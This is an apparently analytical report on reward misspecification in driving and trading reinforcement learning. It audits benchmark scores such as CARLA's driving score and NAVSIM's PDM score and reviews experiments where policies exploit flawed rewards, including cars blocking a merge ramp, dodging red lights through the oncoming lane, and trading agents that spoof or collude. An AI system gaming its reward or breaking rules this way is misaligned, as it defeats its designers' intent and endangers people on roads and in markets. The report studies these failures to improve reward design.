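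Rewards from 2026 can still fail the simplest check, which is whether a car scores higher by staying parked than by driving and then crashing. In *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car whose reward is 1 per metre along the lane, plus a small bonus for speed, minus a penalty for distance from the lane centre. Crashing or leaving the road subtracts 40. A car parked in the middle of its lane scores 0, while a car that keeps to the centre scores more than 0 if it crashes after more than 40 metres, and at least 460 if it crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route. Discounting does not change this ranking, because the crash comes last and its penalty is therefore reduced more than the reward for the metres before it.

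Li and colleagues describe this reward as balancing progress, safety and rule compliance, but it has no term for traffic lights or signs. Their test road consisted of straight and curved segments and may not have needed one. The omission would matter if someone reused the reward in a city.

In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) tried their policy on a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track. Their reward function scores 3.2-second plans. A plan that includes a collision gets −5. Any other plan earns reward for progress, reduced for poor lane position, speeding, discomfort or getting too close to others, but not for running a red light. If each tenth of a second at the speed limit earns 1, a perfect plan is worth about 27 after discounting. One perfect plan followed by a collision is then worth about 24, compared with 0 for a parked truck.

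A collision also cuts off all credit for later driving, worth up to 100 under the same assumption. Losing that credit is probably a stronger deterrent than the −5. The training method also penalises plans that depart from recorded human driving. A crash-or-parked check on the reward alone therefore makes the whole system look more reckless than it is.

### The CARLA driving score

Researchers compare finished driving systems by their scores on public benchmarks. These scores are worth auditing too, because teams choose and tune their systems to raise them, and some now train on them directly. The main score for a route in the CARLA simulator, as CARLA RAI Challenge's *RAI Leaderboard* defines it, is

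driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route that the car completes and P is an infraction penalty. In the older versions, P starts at 1 and shrinks by a fixed factor with every violation. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object and 0.70 for running a red light. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* uses the same four values and 0.80 for running a stop sign.

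A parked car scores 0 because it completes none of the route. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 100 × 0.50 = 50. The driving score fails the crash-or-parked check by construction, because multiplying by positive factors can never bring a score below the parked car's 0.

The old formula also rewarded giving up. Suppose a car hits one vehicle in every tenth of the route. It scores 10 × 0.60 = 6.0 after one tenth, 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 after two and 30 × 0.216 = 6.5 after three. If it finishes the route, it scores 0.6, so its best strategy is to stop after the second tenth. The CARLA organisers report that entrants had worked this out and were deliberately ending their runs early. In March 2025 they changed the formula, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives as

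P = 1 ÷ (1 + sum of c × number of violations)

Here c is 1.0 for each pedestrian hit, 0.70 for each vehicle hit, 0.60 for each static object hit and 0.40 for each red light run. The same bad driver now scores 8.3 after two tenths of the route and 12.5 at the end, so continuing raises the score. The drawback is that repeated violations have less effect. Every red light run cut the score by 30% under the old formula, whereas under the new one the first cuts it by 29% but the tenth by only 8%.

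### The NAVSIM scores

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a different kind of test, in which the system plans the next four seconds of driving in a scene recorded on a real road. A simulator carries out the plan while the other vehicles move as they did in the recording, whatever the car does. The PDM score, named after an earlier rule-based planner, then rates the result. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the formula as

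PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) ÷ 12

NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Both are multipliers, so a serious failure on either brings the score to zero. The terms in brackets are progress (EP), a safe time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each between 0 and 1.

The PDM score does better than the driving score on the crash-or-parked check. A plan that causes an at-fault collision with another vehicle scores 0. A plan that stays put gets no credit for progress but can still get full credit on the other two terms, for a score of 7 ÷ 12, or about 0.58.

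However, this formula has no penalty for running a red light, so a plan that crosses on red can still get the full score of 1 if it stays clear of other traffic for four seconds. *MORE* (2026) explains that *NAVSIM*'s progress term compares the car with a safe upper bound that a rule-based planner supplies. If that planner would go, crossing scores higher than waiting. If it would wait too, a waiting car loses no progress, and both choices get the same score.

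The second version, the extended PDM score, closes this gap. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) sets out both formulas, and *DriveWLA* (2026) writes the new one as

extended PDM score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) ÷ 16

TLC is traffic-light compliance, DDC is driving in the correct direction, and LK is lane keeping. HC and EC replace the old comfort term with two measures of smoothness. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) lists TLC as either 0 or 1, so running a red light now normally brings the score to zero, however much progress the car makes. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) confirms that the first score omitted traffic lights and gave driving direction no weight.

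The evaluator makes one exception, setting a term to 1 for the system's plan if the human driver in the recording scored zero on that term. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes this as not penalising a plan for a rule that the human also broke. That is reasonable when the human crossed a lane line to get around an obstacle, but if the human ran a red light, any plan for that scene can run it without penalty.

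### Training on a benchmark score

The PDM score has become a training reward as well as a test. *FlowR2A* (2026) uses it both to construct rewards and to evaluate the result. *CRAFT* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites six papers in describing methods that improve existing driving policies by combining the PDM score with GRPO. GRPO generates a group of candidate plans for the same situation and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

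Any of these systems that trained on the unmodified first version of the score had no red-light term in its reward. If two candidate plans earn the same on the other terms and only one stops for the light, training favours neither. Testing the policy with the same score will not reveal the problem, but testing with the extended score would.

Leaving rule-violation penalties out of the reward may do little harm while a policy stays close to the behaviour it first learned, usually from human drivers, who mostly stop at red lights. Imitation is not a dependable safeguard, though. Chen and colleagues tested three end-to-end systems, which learn largely by imitation, on Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes. The systems succeeded in only 2 to 5% of the scenarios that test responses to traffic signs, compared with 84% for a rule-based planner. Bad behaviour at lights and signs is therefore weak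 evidence of a bad reward, since it can also come from imitation learning.

Chen and colleagues penalize running red lights in their own reward, but the penalty is small. The reward scores each candidate plan over two seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. Full progress adds 8 per step and running a red light subtracts 40, so the penalty equals half a second of full progress. When stopping would give up much more progress than that, running the light scores higher. A plan that makes full progress for the whole two seconds scores about 133 after discounting, or 93 if it runs a light, while a plan that stands still scores 0. A collision subtracts between 40 and 60, depending on speed, so a plan that collides can also outscore one that stops.

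The training also uses a second reward, based on what happens when the simulated car carries out its chosen plan. This reward subtracts 2 for running a red light and 5 for a collision, and gives nothing for progress. The training also keeps the policy close to its starting point. The arithmetic therefore shows a weakness in only one component, and only testing the finished policy can show whether it runs more red lights.

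Two of the seven researchers behind *CRAFT* work at the carmaker Li Auto, and Selim and Cipriani work at the truck maker TRATON. Both papers describe research systems, and neither presents its reward as the one in a production vehicle. Companies that operate driverless cars generally keep their reward and cost functions private, so outsiders cannot run these checks on them. The high failure rate among academic papers is a poor guide to how those private functions would do, because a company whose cars carry passengers has much stronger reasons to get the crash penalty right than a researcher whose car exists only in a simulator.

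## Why designers leave terms out

Most of the evidence on why designers leave terms out comes from studies of how people write rewards. Designers usually tune rewards by watching what the system does, so they notice common faults more easily than rare ones. Some harms are hard to turn into a number, and strong penalties can stop a system from learning. Commercial pressure probably contributes too, though the evidence for it is indirect.

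### Tuning by trial and error

Published papers seldom explain how researchers designed the reward function, so Knox and colleagues asked them. All eight teams that answered had used some version of trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy on it, watched the result, and changed the weights or the terms until the car drove well enough. This method is common outside driving too. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports that 92% of 24 surveyed experts in reinforcement learning had used it for their most recent reward function.

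Trial and error works well for obvious faults, such as a car driving in circles, because the designer will see them and fix the reward, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose a change to the reward weights makes the average drive 30 seconds faster but also causes one crash in every 1,000 drives. A designer who watches 50 drives has a 95% chance of seeing no crash, so the change looks like a pure improvement. The designer would have to watch about 3,000 drives to have a 95% chance of seeing even one crash.

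Violations can go unnoticed even when they are common. A car that rolls past a stop sign at an empty junction seems to be driving well unless someone is checking for stop signs.

Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train the final policy for longer than the policies they watched while tuning the reward. If so, the final policy has been optimised more thoroughly for that reward than any policy the designers inspected, and a flaw in the reward may show up only then.

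They object to adjusting the task definition until a particular algorithm does well on it, but not to every change made after watching a policy. If a designer sees a car run a red light and realises that the reward should have covered this, adding the term makes the reward a better measure of the task.

### How often experts get it wrong

Booth and colleagues also observed 30 people designing a reward function. They came from four US research universities and had all used or studied reinforcement learning. Seventeen were PhD students. Each participant had an hour, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

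The task was to train a simulated creature on a small grid, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the creature had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. The goal was to maximize the number of steps, out of 200, in which it wasn't hungry. Participants chose the learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

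A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have worked with any of the available algorithms, but 97% of the participants added hints. In the end, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water.

One participant decided that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and gave a reward of 0.3 for each step spent hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under that reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, because walking to the food risks becoming thirsty on the way, which carries a penalty of 1 per step. At some point, 83% of participants reasoned like this, ranking states by how good each was in itself. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The same habit could explain the small collision penalty in the 2019 city-driving reward, which looks severe only when compared with the reward for a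 single step.

The layout of the grid also mattered. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were valid, compared with only 14 when they were in opposite corners. The software placed the food and water at random each time a participant trained a new agent, and participants tried about four different rewards on average, so some may never have seen their final reward with the food and water in opposite corners.

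Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward so closely to one learning set-up that it works badly with others. They checked the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This figure is weaker evidence than the 53%, because the check ignored the algorithm and settings that each participant had chosen.

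However, a separate computer experiment supports the general point. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards for this task by how well the creature performed, then repeated the ranking with different discount factors. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement. A team that reuses a published driving reward with a new algorithm probably can't count on the old weights to strike the same balance.

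The study calls for some caution because most of the participants were students and the task was tiny. But the small task also made their job easier, because they knew the true goal exactly and the four numbers covered everything that mattered. The study is therefore direct evidence that experts set weights badly, but only indirect evidence that they omit terms. Omission seems more likely when nobody gives the designer a complete list of terms.

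Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) later found similar difficulties in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. They asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated lunar lander so that the reward agreed with an expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Five participants saw only the return their reward gave each clip. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and policies trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. The reported average and spread are consistent with one participant whose reward worked nearly every time and four whose rewards almost never did. The other six also saw a score for how well their reward matched the expert's choices, and policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts. The groups were too small to show how much the score helps in general.

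The expert and the engineer are often different people, as Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. The expert describes preferences and limits, and the engineer has to turn them into a formula. A compliance officer might notice at once that a trading system's reward function ignores market abuse, but may never see the function.

Language models can now do much of the work of designing reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a model writes a reward, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the reward using the results. These rewards typically score far above human-written ones on benchmarks. However, later rounds mainly adjust the weights and seldom change the formula's structure, so a term missing at the start may well stay missing.

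The same study shows that people can watch a robot cause harm without noticing it. A simulated robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Force doesn't show on video, and when two of the researchers rated clips of such assistive tasks, their judgements of whether the robot had succeeded agreed only weakly with the benchmark scores.

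### Tuning in recent driving papers

According to *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), most earlier driving research set reward weights from expert knowledge. This doesn't rule out trial and error, and two papers from 2026 report tuning their rewards by experiment.

Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained a car on a simulated street with traffic lights and pedestrian crossings. At first they penalised it for failing to brake within a fixed distance of a red light. The car stopped too early, and when they shortened the distance, it learned to break the rule without being penalised. They replaced the fixed distance with a virtual vehicle at the stop line, which the car treats like any other vehicle in front of it. They set the reward values through "empirical fine-tuning". Trial and error exposed this fault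 because it was frequent and easy to see.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?*, built a system that controls several cars from the roadside and tested it with real vehicles on a university campus. They chose the reward weights by "preliminary empirical tuning across repeated training runs", with collision avoidance as the first priority. They settled on a reward of 100 for getting every car through the intersection and a penalty of 50 for a collision. If those were the only terms, a policy that crashed in 60% of its runs and succeeded in the rest would still score better than one that never moved. The full reward also penalises near misses, but it has no term for traffic law, even though one of the simulated test intersections had traffic lights.

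A reward function can include a term for obeying traffic lights. The reward in *CORAL* (2026), another simulated driving system, includes a large penalty for crossing on red and a bonus for stopping correctly and setting off on green.

### Harms that are hard to measure

Running a red light is fairly easy to detect, because a simulator tracks the colour of the light and the position of the car. Failure to yield is much harder. Sisask and colleagues, whose self-play cars ran stop signs, write that they "have yet to come up with a general algorithm" for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. This is hard partly because the answer depends on the other driver. If a car pulls out and an approaching car slows down, the approaching driver may have had to brake, or may have been slowing down anyway.

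Fault in a collision raises the same problem. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the reward terms of an existing agent for the racing game, including a simple penalty for any collision with another car and "a complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault".

Even when a violation is easy to detect, the designer has to decide how much to subtract for it. Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for obeying the law and found no natural unit, because breaking a law can lead to a fine, hours lost to police and courts, or prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. These penalties also leave out the harm to other people. If the designer adds it, the reward may count the harm from a crash twice. The designer would also need the driving laws of every region, and the penalties for breaking them, in a form that software can use.

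Even if every term in the reward were expressed in money, subtracting only the expected fine would not be enough to prevent violations. Suppose running a red light carries a $200 fine and the police catch one offender in 1,000. The expected fine is 20 cents. A car whose reward function values its passenger's time at $30 an hour would run any light that delayed it by more than 24 seconds, unless the risk of a crash outweighed the time saved.

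Progress is difficult to measure too. Knox and colleagues point out that if every metre earns equal credit, a taxi that always stops halfway gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Passengers would much prefer the second taxi. Designers still include progress, presumably because distance is easy to calculate and the reward has to favour moving over standing still.

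In trading, spoofing is especially hard to express as a penalty. US law defines it as placing a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before it can lead to a trade. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) shows why a list of forbidden actions won't work. A trader who buys, places three bids slightly below the best current bid, sells and then cancels all three bids appears to be spoofing, because the bids create an impression of demand before the sale. The same eight actions in a different order can rule out spoofing. Each action is acceptable on its own, so a penalty for individual actions would either miss spoofing or punish ordinary trading.

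Byrd concludes that there are examples of spoofing but "no programmable definition" of it. Public market data doesn't help much, because it doesn't show which orders came from the same trader. Legal penalties often arrive years later, too late to use for training.

Byrd infers that unintended spoofing by a learning agent may be legal, because the US derivatives regulator has said that reckless trading doesn't count as spoofing. A designer who wants to prevent such spoofing would have to penalise the harmful trading pattern itself, whether or not it is an offence.

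### Pressure to keep penalties small

Safety penalties can interfere with learning. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward that only taught the car to avoid collisions made it "too conservative", so the designers added a reward for speed. *CORAL* penalizes standing idle.

Braoui and colleagues penalised needless stops as heavily as running a red light, to prevent excessive caution. This could cause trouble if it were uncertain whether the car had to stop. Their reward also gives a moderate bonus for a correct stop. If that bonus is no larger than the penalty, the car maximises this part of its reward by stopping only when the probability that it has to stop is above a threshold between a third and a half. Most people would want a car to stop for a pedestrian at a much lower probability. The problem didn't arise in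 their simulation, which gave the car the pedestrians' exact positions.

Ending a run after a collision can also backfire. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal without hitting pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the attempt, a policy without an added safety term ended up colliding every time. One possible reason is that each step carried a small penalty, and colliding early avoided further ones. The designers then let the arm pass through the pillars for a penalty of 0.2 per step. This was sensible for their comparison but would be dangerous on a real machine. Knox and colleagues recommend increasing penalties gradually, which avoids this danger if designers do raise them to full strength.

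The influence of commercial pressure on these omissions is mostly inferred. A car that brakes often or waits too long is unpleasant to ride in, and a trading system that takes less risk usually has a lower expected profit, so companies have reasons to favour speed, smoothness and profit. Tesla's rolling-stop feature fits this explanation but doesn't establish the company's motive. Byrd's trading agent started with a reward of realised profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange, but that was a researcher's choice for an experiment and doesn't show what trading firms do. A firm might also leave a rule out of the reward because it enforces the rule elsewhere, for example with a hard limit on orders, so a missing term is weak evidence that anyone put profit first.

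## Driving experiments in simulation

In a simulator, researchers can give a car a faulty reward on purpose, train it until it scores well on that reward, and count what goes wrong. They can also measure the true objective directly, which is rarely possible on a road. The main evidence comes from a 2022 experiment on highway traffic and from several later systems that learned to drive by self-play.

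### More capable policies can do worse

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tests whether stronger policies exploit reward flaws that weaker ones miss. It defines nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, and four of the nine are for traffic. Pan et al. trained policies of many sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

In the best-known task, cars on a ramp merge onto a highway. Most cars follow a standard model of human driving, and the learning policy sets the acceleration of the rest. The true reward favours short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with average speed, which seems nearly equivalent.

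Small policies merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger policies kept their cars stopped on the ramp, which scores better when the reward is average speed. Suppose one car is waiting to join 20 others on a 1.1-kilometre stretch. If it merges, all 21 cars travel at 22 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 travel at 25 metres per second and take 44 seconds. The average speed is then 23.8 metres per second, even counting the stopped car as zero, which is higher than if it had merged. But if that car is still on the ramp after ten minutes, the average commute is already over 70 seconds.

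Five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward as policies became more capable. For four of them the drop was sudden, because policies above a certain size behaved differently. Three of those four were traffic proxies: average speed in place of commute time, speed measured only near the merge, and too small a penalty for changing lanes. The remaining traffic proxy, which gave acceleration too little weight, did no harm. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic policy finer control over acceleration, its true reward also fell, while its proxy reward stayed about the same.

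The merging example is a little unfair to designers, because average speed was the only proxy tested that correlated negatively with the true reward. The other results are more troubling, since several proxies that correlated strongly with the true reward still led to reward hacking.

A sudden drop gives designers little warning, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically. Their detectors measured how far a policy's actions differed from those of a small, trusted policy. One of the researchers labelled 23 merging policies, seven of them as problematic. Given one problematic and one acceptable policy, the best detector picked out the problematic one 71% of the time. The other two did so 53% and 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

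In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) later left out reward terms deliberately to test whether feedback could replace them. In one task, an agent on a small grid lost 1 for each step forward, gained 1 at the goal and could turn for free, so it turned on the spot forever. In a highway task, the reward had no penalty for changing lanes. A simulated user marked stretches of driving with more than two lane changes in five steps, and a network learned to predict those marks and penalise similar driving. The method corrected the reward in all three tasks tested. However, the simulated user was programmed with what to object to, and working that out is the hard part for a designer who has overlooked something.

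### The Tartu experiment

Sisask and colleagues didn't set out to study missing terms. They wanted a policy that could eventually drive a real car in Tartu, and their stop-sign problem emerged when they tested it in CARLA. Their reward has these terms, with each step lasting a tenth of a second:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 |
| Hitting another vehicle or the road border | Up to −1 at rest, and 10% more for each metre per second of speed |
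| Crossing a traffic-light line on red | Up to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering too hard | Up to −0.01 per step |
| Position in the lane | A small bonus at the centre, a small penalty away from it |
| Facing against the direction of the lane | Up to about −0.025 per step |
| Moving along the road at 2.5 metres per second or more | Up to 0.00025 per step |

The list of reward terms has no penalty at stop lines and nothing about speed limits or giving way to pedestrians. During training, the team gave each car random weights for most of the terms, so that careful and reckless drivers shared the road. For the tests, the team set the penalties to their maximum, so low weights for collisions or red lights can't explain the violations.

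These numbers may explain why the car sometimes avoided a red light by driving in the oncoming lane. Waypoints are about five seconds apart, so a moving car earns roughly 0.05 per second. A red light lasts at most ten seconds in training, so waiting for it loses up to 0.5. Driving straight over the line loses 1, so the car is better off waiting. But driving in the oncoming lane loses at most about 0.25 per second, so a one-second detour is better still. This rough calculation assumes that the car has more waypoints to collect and ignores the risk of a head-on collision. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red.

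The same network drove every car and the weights were random, so the training run also tested how a penalty's size affects behaviour. Pairs of cars that both had a collision weight below 0.1 accounted for 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. One of the cars had a weight that low in 49% of collisions, but in only about 19% of all pairs. This is strong evidence that the weight itself changes behaviour.

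Cars with very low penalty weights for hitting the road border left the road more often, but above a weight of 0.25 the rate stayed flat. Sisask and colleagues suspect that leaving the road has little benefit, so even a modest penalty is enough to prevent it. Running a long red light has a larger benefit and would need a larger penalty.

### Lawful behaviour without a reward

The car learned some lawful driving that no reward term required. The team built 128 scenes in which the car had to turn but started in the wrong lane, and it turned from the wrong lane in only one. For right turns, it usually changed lanes early and gradually. For left turns, it waited until one to three seconds before the turn, which is legal but would alarm a passenger.

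They also built 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No collisions occurred, which is impressive for a policy with no reward for giving way. But the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes, even though it had priority. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one scene, where the car on the side road now gave way. The policy had learned to settle who goes first, apparently without using the stop lines.

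The result was similar with pedestrians. When a pedestrian was walking over a crosswalk, the car yielded in 85% of 64 scenes, either by stopping (14%) or by driving behind the pedestrian (71%). In the other 15% it drove across in front of them. When the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in only 39% of scenes. A walking pedestrian is an obstacle the car has to avoid, but one standing at the kerb is in no danger as long as they stay there.

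The cars seem to have learned from the collision penalty to follow the part of each rule that prevents collisions, and little else. This fits the stop-sign violations in CARLA, most of which happened when there was nobody to give way to. The dangerous violations are harder to explain this way, because the reward did penalise collisions. Sisask and colleagues think the policy relies too heavily on others to cooperate, though relying on cooperation is reasonable when every other driver is a copy of the policy.

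The simulated pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they couldn't cooperate. *SHRED* (2026) instead trains pedestrians and cyclists alongside the cars and gives them their own rewards. A similar set-up could test whether cars learn more courtesy towards pedestrians who can hesitate or turn back.

### Why Gigaflow broke fewer rules

The reward may not be to blame, because a similar one had worked much better. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. Sisask and colleagues based most of their reward on the one used to train that policy. The Gigaflow policy almost never broke a traffic rule in CARLA. The table compares it with the better of the two Tartu policies, using the violation rates that each team reported for three sets of routes.

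| Routes | Policy | Red lights | Stop signs | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Tartu | 2.20 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Gigaflow | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| LAV | Tartu | 3.66 | 2.13 | 0.04 |
| LAV | Gigaflow | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Longest6 | Tartu | 2.82 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Longest6 | Gigaflow | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The two policies collided with other vehicles about equally often, but the Tartu policy broke the rules far more often. If it were simply a worse driver, it would probably have had more collisions too.

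The Gigaflow and Tartu policies may have behaved differently at stop signs because their rewards differed. The main text of the Gigaflow paper lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the appendix that defines each term includes one only for crossing a line on red. If the main text is right, the comparison supports the missing-term explanation, because the policy with the penalty stopped and the one without it didn't. If the appendix is right, Gigaflow's policy learned to stop at signs without any reward for it, and the Tartu result needs another explanation. Sisask and colleagues noticed the contradiction but couldn't resolve it, so Gigaflow is weak evidence either way on stop signs.

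Both rewards penalised crossing on red, so a missing term can't explain the gap in red-light violations. CARLA's different definition of running a light can't explain it either, because the 16% of Tartu violations that involved the oncoming lane would alone give a rate far above Gigaflow's. The remaining possible explanations are scale, maps and the details of training.

The Gigaflow policy had ten times as many parameters as the Tartu policy in the table and trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving, compared with 57. Sisask and colleagues name more training and larger models as one of two ways forward, although model size made little difference in their early experiments. Their other policy trained on 630 years of driving and ran fewer red lights, but it completed much less of each route and hit more vehicles. Their two policies had different architectures, so comparing them doesn't isolate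 the effect of more training.

More training also seems to bring smaller and smaller gains. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a self-play policy already trained on 100 billion steps. Most of its remaining failures were timeouts, in which the car kept yielding or got stuck. They went back to a point before each failure, let the car try again in a more cautious or more aggressive style, and trained the policy on the attempts that worked. An attempt counted only if the car arrived in time without crashing or leaving the road, and without causing a new or earlier crash for anyone else. None of these conditions concerns traffic law, so an attempt that succeeded by running a stop sign could count.

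The situations a car meets in training may matter as much as the distance it drives. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2026) altered scenes to target the current policy's weaknesses. After about 4 million kilometres of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 1.6 billion, the policy avoided at-fault collisions in 99.8% of the first-stage scenes of a difficult benchmark. The tests differ too much to compare the two policies directly. The paper's measure of threat covers near misses, collisions and leaving the road, so it wouldn't direct training towards an empty junction with a stop sign.

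Familiarity with the maps is a strong rival explanation for the results in CARLA, but it can't be the only one. Gigaflow trained on 128 variants of eight CARLA maps, whereas the Tartu policy had never driven on one. But Gigaflow's policy also did better on Waymax, a benchmark built from recordings of real US traffic that neither policy had trained on. It collided in 0.43% of scenes there, compared with 2.20% for the Tartu policy.

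Because Gigaflow discounts future rewards, a long red light gives a car a reason to run it, so the Gigaflow team capped red lights at ten seconds in training. If a car has four goals left just beyond the light, worth 1 each, a ten-second wait lowers their combined value by about 0.13, and a one-minute wait lowers it by about 0.73. With a red-light penalty of 0.5, the car would wait at a ten-second light but run a one-minute light. With the cap, few cars learned that running a light could increase their reward. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that the policy also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks, which they attribute to its reactive nature. The network has no memory, so after a minute at a light it has no record of how long it has waited.

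The Tartu team used the same ten-second limit, so the limit doesn't explain the difference between the two policies. But it shows that a reward's effect depends on the simulator the car trains in. The penalty that worked under this limit might have produced a car that runs red lights in a simulator with realistic lights.

Self-play may not be decisive either. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained by self-play with one trained as the only learner among scripted traffic and found no consistent advantage for self-play, even with twice as many training updates.

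The best evidence on red lights comes from a comparison within Gigaflow, which, like the Tartu policy, takes the reward weights as inputs. Lowering the red-light weight makes the same trained network more likely to run red lights. Scale, maps and training method are identical in that comparison, so only the weight can explain the change. Sisask and colleagues could have run a similar test for stop signs by training two policies, one with a stop-line penalty and one without. Until someone runs that test, the missing penalty is the most likely explanation for the stop-sign violations in their study, but not a proven one.

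### Adding a little human driving

Human driving data can supply some of what a reward leaves out. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a reward that consisted only of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a small network to imitate recorded human drivers. Then they trained a second policy by self-play and penalised it for actions that the imitator would rarely choose.

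The tests placed the policies among recorded traffic. The car caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes without human data, 0.7% with 30 minutes of human driving, and 0.6% with three hours. The share of collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enough to cause serious injury, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the car left the road more often, in 1.2 to 1.4% of scenes, up from 0.6%.

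The car without human data drove very fast, reaching its goal in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for the car with human data. It rushed because the reward shrinks by 1% for every tenth of a second, which makes the goal worth 0.68 to the faster car and 0.53 to the slower one. If a crashed car earns nothing more, rushing would score higher even if it raised the risk of a crash by almost ten percentage points. The designers set this trade-off only implicitly, through a discount rate they probably picked to make learning work.

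In recorded examples, the car trained with human data also kept a greater distance from others, avoided cutting in and gave way at junctions, although the reward had no term for any of these behaviours. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a larger model of human driving for the same purpose, because policies that only maximise a reward may behave in ways people can't anticipate.

This is good evidence that a policy can learn courtesy from imitation without being rewarded for it, but it doesn't extend to traffic law. The policy's inputs describe the car, its neighbours and the road, but not traffic lights or stop signs, so it could stop at a red light only by reacting to the traffic around it. A simulator would need to include stop signs to test whether half an hour of human driving also teaches a car to stop at an empty junction.

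### From simulation to roads

Simulation is good for establishing cause because researchers can change one reward weight and hold everything else fixed. It is much less reliable for predicting how often something will happen on real roads. The Gigaflow policy drove 3 million kilometres between incidents in simulation, while US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But all the other cars in that test were copies of the same policy, set to drive cautiously. Only collisions and leaving the road counted as incidents, so running a red light without hitting anyone didn't count.

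Recorded traffic avoids the problem of copies, but recorded drivers can't react to the test car. Some of them hit it from behind when it slows down, so Cornelisse and colleagues count at-fault collisions separately. In the 200 hardest scenes, even their best policies caused collisions 2.1 to 2.8% of the time, and some of those collisions may have been physically unavoidable.

The Tartu and Gigaflow policies also receive the positions and speeds of nearby objects directly, so they don't have to perceive them. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, this was true of all earlier self-play driving research. Gigaflow added some noise to its simulation, but the Tartu policy trained on perfect information. The Tartu team considers this a more basic obstacle to real driving than the policy's rule-breaking.

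A production vehicle may also have safeguards that these experiments lack. The truck developer PlusAI (2026) trains its planner partly by self-play, but a separate layer checks each proposed path for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows it. A flaw in the planner's reward would affect the truck's driving only if this layer allowed the resulting path. A collision check would probably prevent a truck from pulling out in front of another vehicle, but it wouldn't make the truck stop at a stop sign on an empty road.

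## Trading experiments in simulation

Researchers can also train a trading agent in a simulated market, reward it only for profit, and see what it does. Unlike public market data, a simulation records who placed and cancelled every order. In these experiments, agents have ended up spoofing, running pump-and-dump schemes and colluding. The experiments differ a lot in how much the researchers built in beforehand and in how closely the simulated market resembles a real one.

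### How spoofing and pump-and-dump work

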